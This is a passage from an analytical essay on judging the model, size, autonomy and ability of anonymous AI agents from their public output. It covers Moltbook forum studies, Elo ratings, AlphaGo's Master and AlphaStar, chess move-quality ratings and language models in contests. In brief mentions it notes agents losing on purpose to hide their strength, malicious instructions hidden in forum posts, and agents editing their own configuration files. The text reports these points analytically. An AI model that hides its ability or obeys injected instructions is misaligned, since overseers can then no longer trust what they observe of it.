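| Model | Li's estimate and 90% interval | Nikolić's curve | Nikolić's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion (0.68–6.9) | 122 billion | 111 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion (0.33–3.4) | 163 billion | 111 billion |
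| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion (0.50–5.1) | 866 billion | 433 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.77 trillion (0.24–2.5) | 563 billion | 405 billion |

The lower bounds do not contradict Li's estimates, but the two methods rank the models differently. GPT-4.1 appears to be the largest of the four judging by its knowledge of rare facts, but the smallest judging by its memory of famous texts. The results of at least one method must depend on something besides size, such as the choice of training data or how readily a model completes a quotation.

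Both methods also need far more cooperation than an anonymous account is likely to give. Nikolić's method needs 123,000 queries per model. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs more than 200 billion tokens. It uses response times and the probabilities that some developers' interfaces report for each word, but a forum doesn't show those probabilities. Its estimates are off by about 53% on average for models above 3 billion parameters.

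### From the model to its ability

The next question is whether knowing the model or its size tells an observer how capable the agent is. Lugoloobi and colleagues also measured how many of 75 difficult Wikipedia questions each of their 14 agents answered correctly, with a limit of 40 steps per question. The table shows seven of the agents.

| Model | Parameters | Finished | Correct | F1 of identification |
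|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Undisclosed | 72 | 66 (88%) | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | Undisclosed | 75 | 49 (65%) | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 54 | 47 (63%) | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Undisclosed | 27 | 26 (35%) | 53% |
| GLM-4.6V | 106 billion | 46 | 22 (29%) | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 25 | 9 (12%) | 65% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7 billion | 10 | 2 (3%) | 90% |

These results support the indirect route in one respect. The models differ so much that knowing which one is running in this harness helps a great deal in predicting how well the agent will do. Knowing only the model family is not enough, however, since one Qwen3.5 model gets 12% right and another gets 63%.

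How easily the classifier recognised a model was not clearly related to how well the model answered (the correlation was 0.14, which could easily be chance). The weakest model in the table was among the easiest to recognise. An observer can therefore use a fingerprint to estimate ability only by identifying the model and looking up its published record.

Size is a poor substitute for that record. Qwen3.5-27B answered more than twice as many questions correctly as GLM-4.6V, which has about four times as many parameters. Across 30 models, Li found that size accounted for only 52% of the variance in scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions. Among models of the same size, GPQA Diamond scores rose by about 2 percentage points with each later month of release, while scores on Li's own test barely changed. Developers have found ways to get better reasoning from the same number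 of parameters, but apparently no way to store more facts in them.

This makes a model's age at least as important as its size. Under a trend known as the Densing Law, the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halves about every three and a half months. At that rate, a model could match one nearly eleven times its size from a year earlier (2^(12/3.5) ≈ 10.8). A one-year error in a model's release date would then distort an estimate of its reasoning more than a threefold error in its size.

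An observer who correctly identifies the model still doesn't know how the operator runs it, including how many steps it is allowed. Gemini 3 Flash correctly answered 26 of the 27 questions it finished, a better rate than GPT-5.4's, but it ran out of steps on the other 48. Those may have been harder, so its score with more steps is unknown, but an operator who allowed more might well see a much more capable agent. Letting a model reason at length before it answers raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on Li's test by 17 points and lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 11. The harness can also make a difference, as it did for Claude Opus 4.8 on office tasks.

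A model's name can be misleading, because companies that host the model may alter the model, for example by storing its parameters less precisely to save memory. Li cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 tested services offering Meta's Llama models produced output that differed statistically from the original's.

The observer should therefore treat a published record as a starting estimate and revise it after seeing the agent do something clearly harder or fail repeatedly at something easier.

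An unreleased model has no public record for an observer to look up. In late April 2024 an unexplained model called gpt2-chatbot appeared on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. Its reasoning impressed users, and many guessed that it was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. Its replies named OpenAI as its developer, but this was weak evidence, since models trained on ChatGPT's output often give the same answer. Two models with similar names followed in May. When OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May, William Fedus, a researcher at the company, confirmed that one of those two had been a version of GPT-4o.

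The users identified the right company but the wrong model. They were also right that the model was strong, as GPT-4o went to the top of the site's rankings, but they learned this by giving it problems to solve, not by identifying it. Estimating its size would have misled them, because GPT-4o scores 65.4% on Li's questions and the older GPT-4 scores 68.6%. By Li's formula, GPT-4o would be about 1.6 times smaller.

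## How much of an agent's behaviour is its own?

The people who tested gpt2-chatbot knew that a model had written its answers. Readers of an agent's posts on a public site usually can't be sure that a model wrote them, because the account's operator may have written or improved them. To estimate the agent's ability, an observer has to discount any help from the operator.

Suppose an observer judges 90 of an account's 100 posts to be good, and a person wrote a share h of the 100, all of them good. The agent's own rate of good posts is then

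(0.9 − h) / (1 − h)

Suppose 90 of an account's 100 posts succeed, and every post a person wrote for the agent is among those 90. If the person wrote nothing, the agent's success rate is 90%. If the person wrote 50 of the posts, it is 80%, and if they wrote 90, it is zero. When we don't know how much a person helped, successes no longer set a lower limit on the agent's ability, much as failures set no upper limit when we don't know how hard the agent tried. It also matters which posts the person wrote. If they took over whenever the subject was difficult, the agent's 80% measures only its success on easy subjects.

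Directing an agent and doing its work for it both make the agent less autonomous, but only the second makes the result worthless as evidence of the agent's ability. An agent told to write about consciousness still has to write the essay, whereas an operator who pastes in a finished essay has done that work.

### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit, opened in late January 2026. It was for AI agents only, but people could watch. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, as the Rathbun account did. Within days, Moltbook's agents were discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism, declaring humanity obsolete and apparently inventing a private language.

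*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) quotes Elon Musk, who called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing". Both phrases refer to the idea that AI could begin to advance rapidly beyond human control. Dhruv Batra, who had worked on a 2017 Facebook experiment with negotiating bots, told Fortune (2026) that people were reading intentions into software, as they had with those bots.

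The security company Wiz soon found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. A person could post as an agent with a simple request, and the site could not check whether a supposed agent was an AI. Wiz concluded that Moltbook was largely people operating fleets of bots.

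That describes the registrations better than the conversations. In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) found only 6,159 agents that had posted or commented by 31 January. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) followed the site for 40 days and found 106,916 owner accounts on X, nearly all linked to a single agent. They took this to mean that nobody was running a fleet of agents. But 71% of those owner accounts had neither a picture nor a description, and someone with a fleet could have opened a new X account for each agent.

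At least one fleet probably did exist. On 5 February, four accounts posted about 118,000 comments. When two of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concluded from this that one person controlled all four. The accounts were clearly automated, but this doesn't show that they acted autonomously.

### Measuring autonomy by timing

Li (not the Li who estimated model sizes) tried to separate the agents' own activity from their operators'. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a schedule, called its heartbeat. At first, Moltbook instructed agents to wait at least four hours between visits. On each visit, an agent reads the feed, decides whether to post or comment, and goes dormant again. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, while a person could prompt it at any time and make the intervals uneven.

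The measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. If an account's gaps are 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours, the mean is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.63 hours, so the coefficient is about 0.16. Gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours also average 4 hours, but their standard deviation is 6 hours, so the coefficient is 1.5.

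Li treats a coefficient below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence. Li excludes comments because agents can also answer mentions between heartbeats. The data cover 226,938 posts by 55,932 accounts over two weeks, but Li could classify only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts.

| Coefficient of variation | Li's interpretation | Accounts | Share of classified accounts | Share of all accounts |
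|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Leaning autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Ambiguous | 2,941 | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
| Too few posts | Unclassified | 46,094 | – | 82.4% |

The 15.3% is a share of the classified accounts, although the paper's summary calls it a share of "active agents". The timing of the other 82% of accounts is unknown.

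### Other causes of irregular timing

An agent that wakes on a regular schedule may still post irregularly. If it wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability p each time, its coefficient is √(1 − p), which is 0.71 when p is 0.5 and 0.95 when p is 0.1. The coefficient falls below 0.5 only when p is above 0.75. Li's method would therefore classify many unprompted agents as ambiguous.

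Agents can also exceed 1.0 without human prompting. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026), a study of how Moltbook's agents describe and reason about themselves, lists several causes, including mentions by other agents, limits on posting frequency, a laptop shutting down and an owner running out of tokens. Moltbook also changed the schedule during the two weeks Li studied. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that on 5 February its instructions went from a visit every four hours to one every 30 minutes. An agent that posted 30 times at four-hour intervals and then 240 times at half-hour intervals would score about 1.2.

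Zerhoudi and colleagues also examined the 100 most active agents that were still running at the end of their study. Using a cut-off of 0.7, they classified 99 as irregular, yet the busiest agent had made 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them. They counted comments as well as posts, so their results do not directly contradict Li's, but the results show that plainly automated accounts can have very irregular timing.

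Posts written by a person can also be mistaken for an agent's. Lewis argues that regular timing can settle whether an account is automated, while irregular timing is only evidence. But even regular timing does not show who wrote the posts, since an operator can write them and have a script publish them every four hours.

Li also compared the timing classes with two other signals, content (such as advertising or wording that suggested the agent had completed an assignment) and the kind of X account that owned the agent. Neither was associated with the timing classes (for content, Cramér's V was 0.04, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). Li concludes that the signals capture different aspects of human involvement. But Li chose them because they should accompany human influence, so the result could equally mean that some of them do not measure it.

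### The shutdown as an experiment

The main support for the method is therefore a natural experiment. Moltbook went offline because of the security breach, for 44 hours by Li's account, and the restart cancelled every agent's login. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with "36.9% overall". Li infers that accounts under human control returned first, which is what we would expect if irregular timing indicates human control.

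The 36.9% figure does not match the 54.8% that Li gives for all classified accounts. It may come from an earlier analysis, since Li mentions that preliminary figures for human influence were lower. Using 54.8% as the baseline reduces the difference from 51 percentage points to 33.

That is still a large difference, but it has another explanation. A person had to log each agent back in, so the first accounts to return were those whose owners were paying attention. Attentive owners may prompt their agents more often, but they may also just restart them sooner. Elsewhere, Li states that scheduled agents needed no new login and resumed before the human operators did, citing a rise in the share of autonomous accounts from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% just after it. Li treats both results as confirmation of the method, although they contradict each other about which accounts returned first.

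The shutdown's dates are also uncertain. Li dates it from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, about 68 hours. Starting a day later would give the stated 44 hours. Either way, the site should have had no posts or comments on 2 February, but Li counts 101 comments from the four flooding accounts that day, and Lewis quotes a post from then. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a surge of activity around 1 and 2 February.

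Any agent that the shutdown did silence would look less autonomous. Li excludes gaps of less than a second but describes no correction for the shutdown. An agent that posted every four hours for twelve days, apart from a single 48-hour gap, would score about 1.2 and count as human-influenced. This effect may partly explain why far more accounts looked regular when Li examined three days at a time.

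### Who started the viral episodes?

Li traced six viral subjects to their first posts, none of which came from a clearly autonomous account. The first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion came from irregular accounts. The first anti-human post came from an ambiguous account, with a coefficient of 0.88. Li still attributes the anti-human episode to people, because such posts became seven times rarer after the restart.

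The accounts behind the other two episodes had no timing class. Li traces one of these episodes, the habit of writing about "my human", to Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. The other was talk of secret languages, and Li leaves its origin open.

So the finding depends on four classified accounts. Only 15.3% of all classified accounts count as autonomous, so four picked at random would include no autonomous accounts about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

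A judgment about autonomy can also distort a judgment about ability, as in the consciousness episode. The episode's first post, on 28 January, discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considers this sophistication consistent with careful human composition, but language models write such posts easily. An observer who treats quality as a sign of a human author can never credit an agent with good work.

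The post was probably by an agent called Dominus, since Lewis cites a Dominus post about error correction across domains. That night, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Nobody types that fast, so software was publishing for the account, although its operator may have chosen the subject.

### What shallow conversations show about ability

Other researchers examined how the agents conversed. One measure is reciprocity, the share of links between agents that run in both directions because each has responded to the other. Studies cited by Zerhoudi and colleagues found that it is typically between 22% and 60% on human platforms. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fourth dataset, which the table adds.

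| Study | Period | Reciprocity | Depth | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | First 3.5 days | 19.7% | 93.5% of comments got no reply | 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates |
| Li | Two weeks | 1.1% | 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post | – |
| Feng and colleagues | One month | 2.9% | Replies to replies were rare (0.5%) | 30.4% of post titles appeared at least three times |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 40 days | 3.3% | In 85.6% of threads, no comment got a reply | – |

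The figures are not fully comparable. Li had complete threads for only 11.6% of comments, and a missing reply makes an exchange look one-sided. Zerhoudi and colleagues also missed some of the more deeply nested comments. But all four studies found mostly shallow conversations.

Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute much of the agents' behaviour to Moltbook's checklist, which had them check the feed, perhaps comment, perhaps post, and move on. Under those instructions, 91.4% of authors never commented on their own posts, but this does not show that the agents were unable to hold a conversation. When Moltbook limited what new agents could do on their first day, their average number of actions fell from 33 to 4. Advice such as "upvote good posts" had little effect until it became a step in the checklist.

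Repetition is even harder to interpret. Feng and colleagues found that 57% of all posts, and 96% of those on 9 February, were lines of code for trading a token called mbc-20. A short script can produce these lines, so averages for the whole site partly describe programs much simpler than a language model. Of 886 posts discussing the token in communities devoted to other subjects, 305 were complaints about it. Whoever wrote the complaints could recognise spam, but it is unclear from the posts whether that was an agent or its owner.

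The agents' public profiles do not reveal much about their instructions either. Only 6% of posts and 11% of comments matched the posting agent's stated interests more closely than 95% of random pairings did. *When Agents Talk* (2026) argues that the operator's configuration files determine what an agent believes and discusses, but those files are normally private. Humans may not have written everything in them. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) notes that agents can edit their own SOUL.md file if they have permission.

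The site as a whole resembled human communities in some ways. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and found, for example, that a few agents produced much of the activity and that attention to posts faded over time. Holtz points out that such large-scale patterns also arise in systems with no real social interaction, so they are not evidence that the individual agents are capable.

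### Speed as evidence of authorship

Timing is more useful for showing that a person could not have written something. Lewis studied an agent called eudaemon_0, which published 310 posts and 6,224 comments in eleven days, about one comment every two and a half minutes, day and night. Two of the comments, of 704 and 763 characters, appeared less than a thousandth of a second apart. A person could have prepared those two in advance, but could hardly have kept up the overall rate for eleven days.

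Some of what eudaemon_0 wrote was substantial. For example, it recommended that agents read Moltbook through a disposable helper that has no passwords and returns only summaries, which is a sensible defence against malicious instructions hidden in posts. But the agent's regular job was to build a security tool for its owner, so some of the ideas may have come from the owner's instructions.

Lewis argues that the agents could not have learned about Moltbook in training, because their models were older than the site. They must have used information from their files and from what they read on the site, which is some evidence of ability. Their tendency to discuss their own nature is weaker evidence, since OpenClaw's standard SOUL.md file includes the line "You're becoming someone".

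The best evidence of unaided writing would be a long reply that deals with the details of a post only seconds old, because nobody could have prepared or typed it in time. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 52% of first comments on Moltbook arrived within a minute. But they also found no argumentative connection between the comment and the post in 65% of the pairs they classified, so the share that would qualify is much smaller. A qualifying reply would show that the agent can read and write at least that well, but would show little about other abilities, such as planning.

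Moltbook later tried to verify its agents directly. From 25 February, its instructions required them to solve a maths puzzle before a new post became visible. A person can pass such a test by giving the puzzle to a chatbot, and an agent can fail it for reasons other than ability. The site briefly suspended eudaemon_0 for failing a verification challenge. Lewis suggests that an agent following eudaemon_0's own security advice could not answer one.

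Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. In an internal post quoted in TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, Meta's Vishal Shah described the site as a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". Such a registry can show who is responsible for an agent, but not how much of its work the owner did. The site was still online in July, although most of its early agents had stopped posting by March.

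To account properly for an owner's help, an observer would need a record of what the owner told the agent and when. Researchers who run agents themselves can keep such a record, and some do in tests on long real-world tasks, but Moltbook's public data contain only what the accounts published.

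## What do results in open competition show?

Ability is easier to judge in a rated game than on Moltbook, where the agents had no agreed task and nobody could say what would have counted as success. In a rated game, the goal is known, the server keeps the score, and the opponents have track records. An agent must be able to play to keep beating good players, though it can still lose on purpose to hide its strength.

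### From results to a rating

Chess federations and many game servers use versions of a rating system devised by Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master. As Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, it rests on one idea: the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will share the points. If a player is rated R and the opponent R₀, the player's expected score per game is

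E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₀ − R)/400))

The Elo rating formula is the formula from item response theory with an opponent in place of the question. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 76%.

An observer can also use the formula backwards. If an agent scores a share S of the points against opponents rated R₀, its performance rating is

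R₀ + 400 · log₁₀(S / (1 − S))

An agent that scores 75% against players rated 1500 therefore performs at 1500 + 400 · log₁₀(3), or about 1690.

That number is more reliable when it is based on more games. If the agent won 15 games out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its strength is about 1510 to 1910. If it won 150 out of 200, the interval is about 1635 to 1750. The formula gives an infinite performance rating to an agent that wins every game, so federations adjust it for that case.

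A server's displayed rating reacts more slowly. After each game it changes by K · (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant the organisers choose. If K is 32, an agent that wins every game against equally rated opponents gains 16 points per game and needs 63 games to climb from 1500 to 2500. If its operator then switched to a weaker model, the account would keep the old model's rating for a while.

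Ratings are also relative. Adding 500 points to everybody's rating would not change any of the predictions, so a rating of 1690 on one server does not necessarily mean the same as 1690 on another.

### The Go player called Master

On 29 December 2016 an unknown account began beating professionals on Tygem, an online server for the board game Go. It was called Magister at first and Master from the next day. After 30 games it moved to another server, FoxGo, and by 4 January it had won 60 games and lost none. It beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, three times. The server recorded one further game as a tie because Chen Yaoye's connection failed.

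Players soon suspected that the account was a program because it hardly rested between games, but they were less sure whose it was. According to Scientific American's *Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players*, many thought of AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that had beaten Lee Sedol earlier in 2016, but Chinese and South Korean teams were also working on Go programs. Ke Jie had been told privately whose program it was. Before the answer was public, the British player Jon Diamond called the results "extremely impressive whoever/whatever it is", a sound estimate of ability made without knowing who or what was playing.

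Quartz's *The AI Master bested the world's top Go players* reports that the account then wrote "I'm AlphaGo's Doctor Huang" in the chat, meaning Aja Huang of DeepMind. The company's head, Demis Hassabis, confirmed that Master was a new version of AlphaGo.

Master won 60 games and lost none, so its record sets a lower limit on its strength but no upper limit. If its opponents were all equally strong, its chance of beating any one of them was at least 95%, with 95% confidence, which places it at least about 515 Elo points above them.

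Two things complicate these results. First, players had only 20 or 30 seconds for most of their moves in nearly all the games, and Rémi Coulom, a developer of Go programs, told Scientific American that fast games favour computers. He still expected the results to hold in slow games, and in May 2017 Master beat Ke Jie 3–0 in a full-length match. Second, a person entered the program's moves by hand, and DeepMind staff later disclosed that the operator had twice accidentally entered a different move from the one AlphaGo chose.

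### AlphaStar on the StarCraft II ladder

DeepMind's next anonymous trial was a better-designed measurement. StarCraft II is a strategy game in which two players build armies and fight in real time, each playing one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg). In July 2019, players on the European servers could opt in to a chance of playing against an AI called AlphaStar. Most did, and nobody was told which opponent was AlphaStar.

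In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe the conditions under which AlphaStar played. The server's matchmaking system chose its opponents. AlphaStar saw the game through a movable camera, as people do, and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. DeepMind tested three versions, with a separate agent for each race. One version had only learned to imitate human games, and the other two had then trained for 27 and 44 days against copies of themselves and other AI players. The ratings of the 27-day version come from a player's post in a Blizzard forum thread, *AlphaStar paper is out*.

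| Version | Games per race | Rating as Protoss / Terran / Zerg | Standing among about 90,000 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30 | 3,607 / 3,947 / 3,544 | Top 16% |
| 27 days' further training | 60 | 6,066 / 5,621 / 5,920 | Top 0.5% |
| 44 days' further training | 30 | 6,275 / 6,048 / 5,835 | Top 0.15% |

The final version reached Grandmaster, the game's highest league, with all three races.

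Opponents identified the middle version after 50 games, from its account activity and its actions rather than its skill. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that players noticed three accounts with exactly the same number of games over a similar period. In the replays, they saw actions that would be very hard or impossible for a person. DeepMind then spread the final version's games over several accounts and switched between them.

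The final version won 61 of its 90 games. According to a forum thread, *AlphaStar reaches GM in all three races*, it won 25 of 30 as Protoss and 18 of 30 with each of the other races. Vinyals (2019) states in *Reporting Summary* that Blizzard (the game's publisher) and professional players considered 60 games enough to rate a new professional-level player to within 50 points. That looks optimistic, because under the paper's own rating formula the standard error is about 90 points after 60 evenly matched games and about 130 after 30. The Zerg agent's rating fell by 85 points after 17 more days of training, although the agents for all three races improved steadily in DeepMind's internal matches. Chance would easily explain that drop, but not the gap of more than 2,000 points between the imitating agents and the final ones.

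A single rating also hides how an agent wins, because the ladder awards the same points whether a win comes from fast, precise control of units or from good planning. *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions* (Irpan, 2019) reports a rough consensus by late 2019 that AlphaStar still had clear gaps in its knowledge of the game and won through very good control. The professional player Dario Wünsch, who had helped DeepMind set the limits on AlphaStar's speed, thought its control was excellent but within what a human could theoretically achieve.

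Elo's formula also assumes that strength is one-dimensional, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will usually beat C. StarCraft strategies can instead form a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. In one experiment by Vinyals and colleagues, two training methods produced agents with nearly equal Elo ratings, 1,540 and 1,519. But the first kind won at least 71% of its games against each of its earlier versions, while the second won only 46% against the hardest of its earlier versions. The ratings alone did not show this difference. The ladder games could not reveal such a weakness either, because anonymous opponents had no chance to study AlphaStar and prepare for it, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge.

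### Reading skill from the moves

Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, rates chess players by the quality of their moves rather than by their results. A game's result depends partly on the opponent and on luck, and a professional who plays 50 games in a year produces only 50 results but well over a thousand moves.

The method needs a chess engine, a program that analyses positions, to put a value on every legal move. Values are in pawns, so a move that is 0.5 worse than the best one costs about as much as losing half a pawn. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, then model how likely a player is to choose each move. For a move that is worse than the best by δ (scaled down when one side is already well ahead), they calculate

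y = e^(−(δ/s)^c)

Here s is the player's sensitivity (a player with a smaller s notices smaller differences), and c is the player's consistency in avoiding bad moves. If p₀ is the probability of choosing the best move, the probability of choosing another move is p₀^(1/y), and the probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 1.

In an even position with only two legal moves, one of them half a pawn worse than the other, the model predicts that players rated 2700 (fitted values s = 0.080, c = 0.513) will choose the better move 83% of the time, and players rated 1600 (s = 0.168, c = 0.436) 74% of the time. One such choice reveals almost nothing about the player, but several hundred reveal a lot.

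Regan and Haworth fitted the model to games between players of nearly equal rating, with at least 5,000 positions for each level. The table shows part of the result for 2006 to 2009.

| Elo rating of the players | Moves that matched the engine's first choice | Average error per move, scaled, in pawns |
|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 56.3% | 0.056 |
| 2400 | 51.8% | 0.074 |
| 2000 | 46.1% | 0.115 |
| 1600 | 42.9% | 0.137 |

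Comparing an unknown player's average error with the table would give a misleading rating if the player's games had been unusually easy or hard. University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 9+: General Methodological Issues Seen Via Intrinsic Performance Ratings* describes a way to avoid this problem. Regan's program first finds the s and c that best fit the player's moves. It then calculates the average error that a virtual player with those values would make in a fixed set of 150 games, and converts that error into a rating. This compares all players on the same positions without requiring them to take a test. No comparable method works for forum posts, because no program can list everything an account might have written and rate each alternative.

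TIME reports that the International Chess Federation, FIDE, pays Regan to monitor tournaments for players who secretly get help from an engine. Here the model uses a player's official rating to predict how often the player should agree with the engine. Suppose it predicts 150 matches in 300 moves, with a standard deviation of 8, and the player makes 182. The player's z-score, the number of standard deviations above the prediction, is then (182 − 150)/8 = 4.

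*Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* puts the natural frequency of a z-score of 4 or higher at about 1 in 31,574. Such a score isn't conclusive by itself, because many players are tested. Regan's software recorded more than 31,000 performances in 2015, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Ken Regan ’81*, so about one honest player should have reached a 4 that year by luck alone. A Chess.com user's post, *FIDE*, gives the federation's threshold for suspicion as 4.5, or about 1 in 300,000.

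A high z-score shows that the moves were too good for the player's rating. It does not show whether a person got help, a program played the whole game or an improving teenager's rating is out of date. Style can help to tell these cases apart, because engines and people make different mistakes. Regan, Biswas and Zhou found in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* that average errors grow as either side gets further ahead, and that the effect is much stronger for humans than for computers. This helps in catching cheats but is a problem for rating machines, since Regan and Haworth fitted their scale to human games. An automated agent that does not play like a human could get a rating that does not match its results, much as the 960-line program got an average IQ score.

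### When the agent is stronger than the engine

Regan and Haworth wanted an engine so far ahead of the players that it would be "relatively omniscient", but the one they used was only roughly as strong as the best players in their data. They ran Rybka 3 at a setting they estimated at about 2650 to 2700, because a deeper search would have taken too long.

If an agent calculates further ahead than the reference engine, a move that the method counts as an error may be a mistake, or it may be better than the engine's choice. Suppose the engine rates a sacrifice 0.3 pawns below its own first choice, but the sacrifice forces a win twenty moves later, beyond the engine's search depth. The method records a 0.3-pawn error for the agent that plays it. A copy of the engine would match every first choice and appear perfect, so the better player could receive the lower rating.

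Chess engines are now strong enough to judge any human player. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* lists the engine Stockfish 16 at a rating of 3544, while Magnus Carlsen was the only person above 2800. The best engines are harder to judge because no much stronger engine exists. *How to Catch a Chess Cheater* reports that Regan's model puts perfect play at about 3600, so there may be little room for a stronger one.

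Computers have worked out the correct result for every chess position with up to seven pieces, so an observer can check any player's moves in those positions, however strong the player. In 1978 the grandmaster Walter Browne, with king and queen against king and rook, tried to beat a computer that defended perfectly. The ending is a theoretical win, but Browne failed at his first attempt and needed extensive study before succeeding at his second. Most online activity is more like Go in 2016, when the only available judges were weaker than the player. For example, the Go program Master invaded a corner early, contrary to professional practice, and professionals took the move seriously because Master kept winning.

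### Language models in contests, and how much was luck

Since 2025, developers have entered general-purpose language models, and systems built on them, in contests designed for people. Unlike Master, these entrants competed under their own names.

AI systems did best at programming. In July 2025 an OpenAI system came second to Przemysław Dębiak in the heuristic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals. The ten-hour contest had only one optimisation problem, so the ranking might well have been different with another problem. In September, at the world finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, both outside the official ranking. The best of the 139 human teams solved 11. Luck matters less at the ICPC, because a program can hardly pass the hidden tests by accident. But a perfect score sets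 only a lower limit on ability, and the contest did not restrict the AI systems to the computing power a student team has.

Forecasting results are noisier. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a public tournament with about 60 questions on future events, a system from the British start-up Mantic finished eighth among more than 500 entrants. Luck can affect rankings based on so few questions. Suppose 60 independent events each have a 75% probability of happening, and one forecaster always says 75% while another always says 60%. If they are scored by squared error, the worse forecaster will still finish ahead about 9% of the time. Real questions often depend on the same news, which increases the role of luck. Eighth place is therefore good evidence that the system forecast better than the typical entrant, but weak evidence that it forecast better than the entrant who came twentieth.

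Trading results over a few weeks are even weaker evidence of cognitive capacity. In autumn 2025 the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about 17 days, in a contest called Alpha Arena. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max won with a gain of about 22%. Four of the six models lost money, including GPT-5, which lost more than 60% of its stake. If an account's value typically moves by 5% a day, chance alone gives its 17-day return a standard deviation of about 21%. The luckiest of six traders with no skill would then gain about 26% on average, more than Qwen3 Max did. The large losses are somewhat more informative, since they show at least that some models took big risks.

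In August 2025 Kaggle, a Google company that runs data-science contests, held a chess tournament for eight language models. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final. If no games were drawn, a match between two equally strong players would end 4–0 to one of them about once in eight times. The moves were better evidence of playing strength than the score. Magnus Carlsen, who was commentating, put o3's play at about 1200, the level of a casual club player, and Grok's at about 800, the level of a beginner.

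Developers have since replaced all of these models with stronger ones. The results may also be selectively reported, since a company can enter many contests and announce only the ones that went well. Ladder ratings like AlphaStar's largely avoid this problem.

### Does a high rating carry over to other tasks?

OpenAI's models could outscore the world's best student programmers within weeks of o3 playing chess like a casual player. In people, such a gap would mostly reflect practice, and one might expect a brilliant programmer to improve quickly at chess. The ratings do not show whether the same is true of an agent, because they measure what it can do now in one game.

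Specialised programs transfer even less. Stockfish plays chess far better than any human and can do nothing else. AlphaStar consisted of separate networks for the three races, so an observer could not infer from its Protoss agent's rating whether that agent could play Zerg. AlphaStar also played on only four of the seven maps, because Blizzard had introduced the other three a few weeks before the trial and DeepMind did not retrain it. A human grandmaster would be expected to cope with a new map. Dave Churchill, an AI researcher quoted by Scientific American, thought that AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen.

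Because of this limit, Hernández-Orallo required good performance over a variety of games before calling a player intelligent. This requirement is hard to check by observation alone. An observer would need to follow the same agent through several environments, and an account on a Go server has no visible link to one on a forecasting site. The environments would also have to make different demands, since high ratings in chess, Go and draughts would be little evidence of an agent's ability to learn an unfamiliar game. Organisers of general game playing competitions test that ability directly by giving programs the rules of unfamiliar games shortly before play begins, so they act more as examiners than as observers.

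One rating is often enough for narrower purposes. To arrange evenly matched games, a server needs only an estimate of how well each account plays that game, and the rating provides this whether a person, a program or both together choose the moves.

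## What do long real-world tasks show?

A rating covers only one game, and most online work is not a game. Some researchers therefore give an agent one long job in the real world, such as running a shop, and study how it performs. Because they run the agent themselves, they know its model and harness and can log every step. These records also make it possible to check how much an observer without the logs could have inferred about the agent.

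### Why benchmarks are not enough

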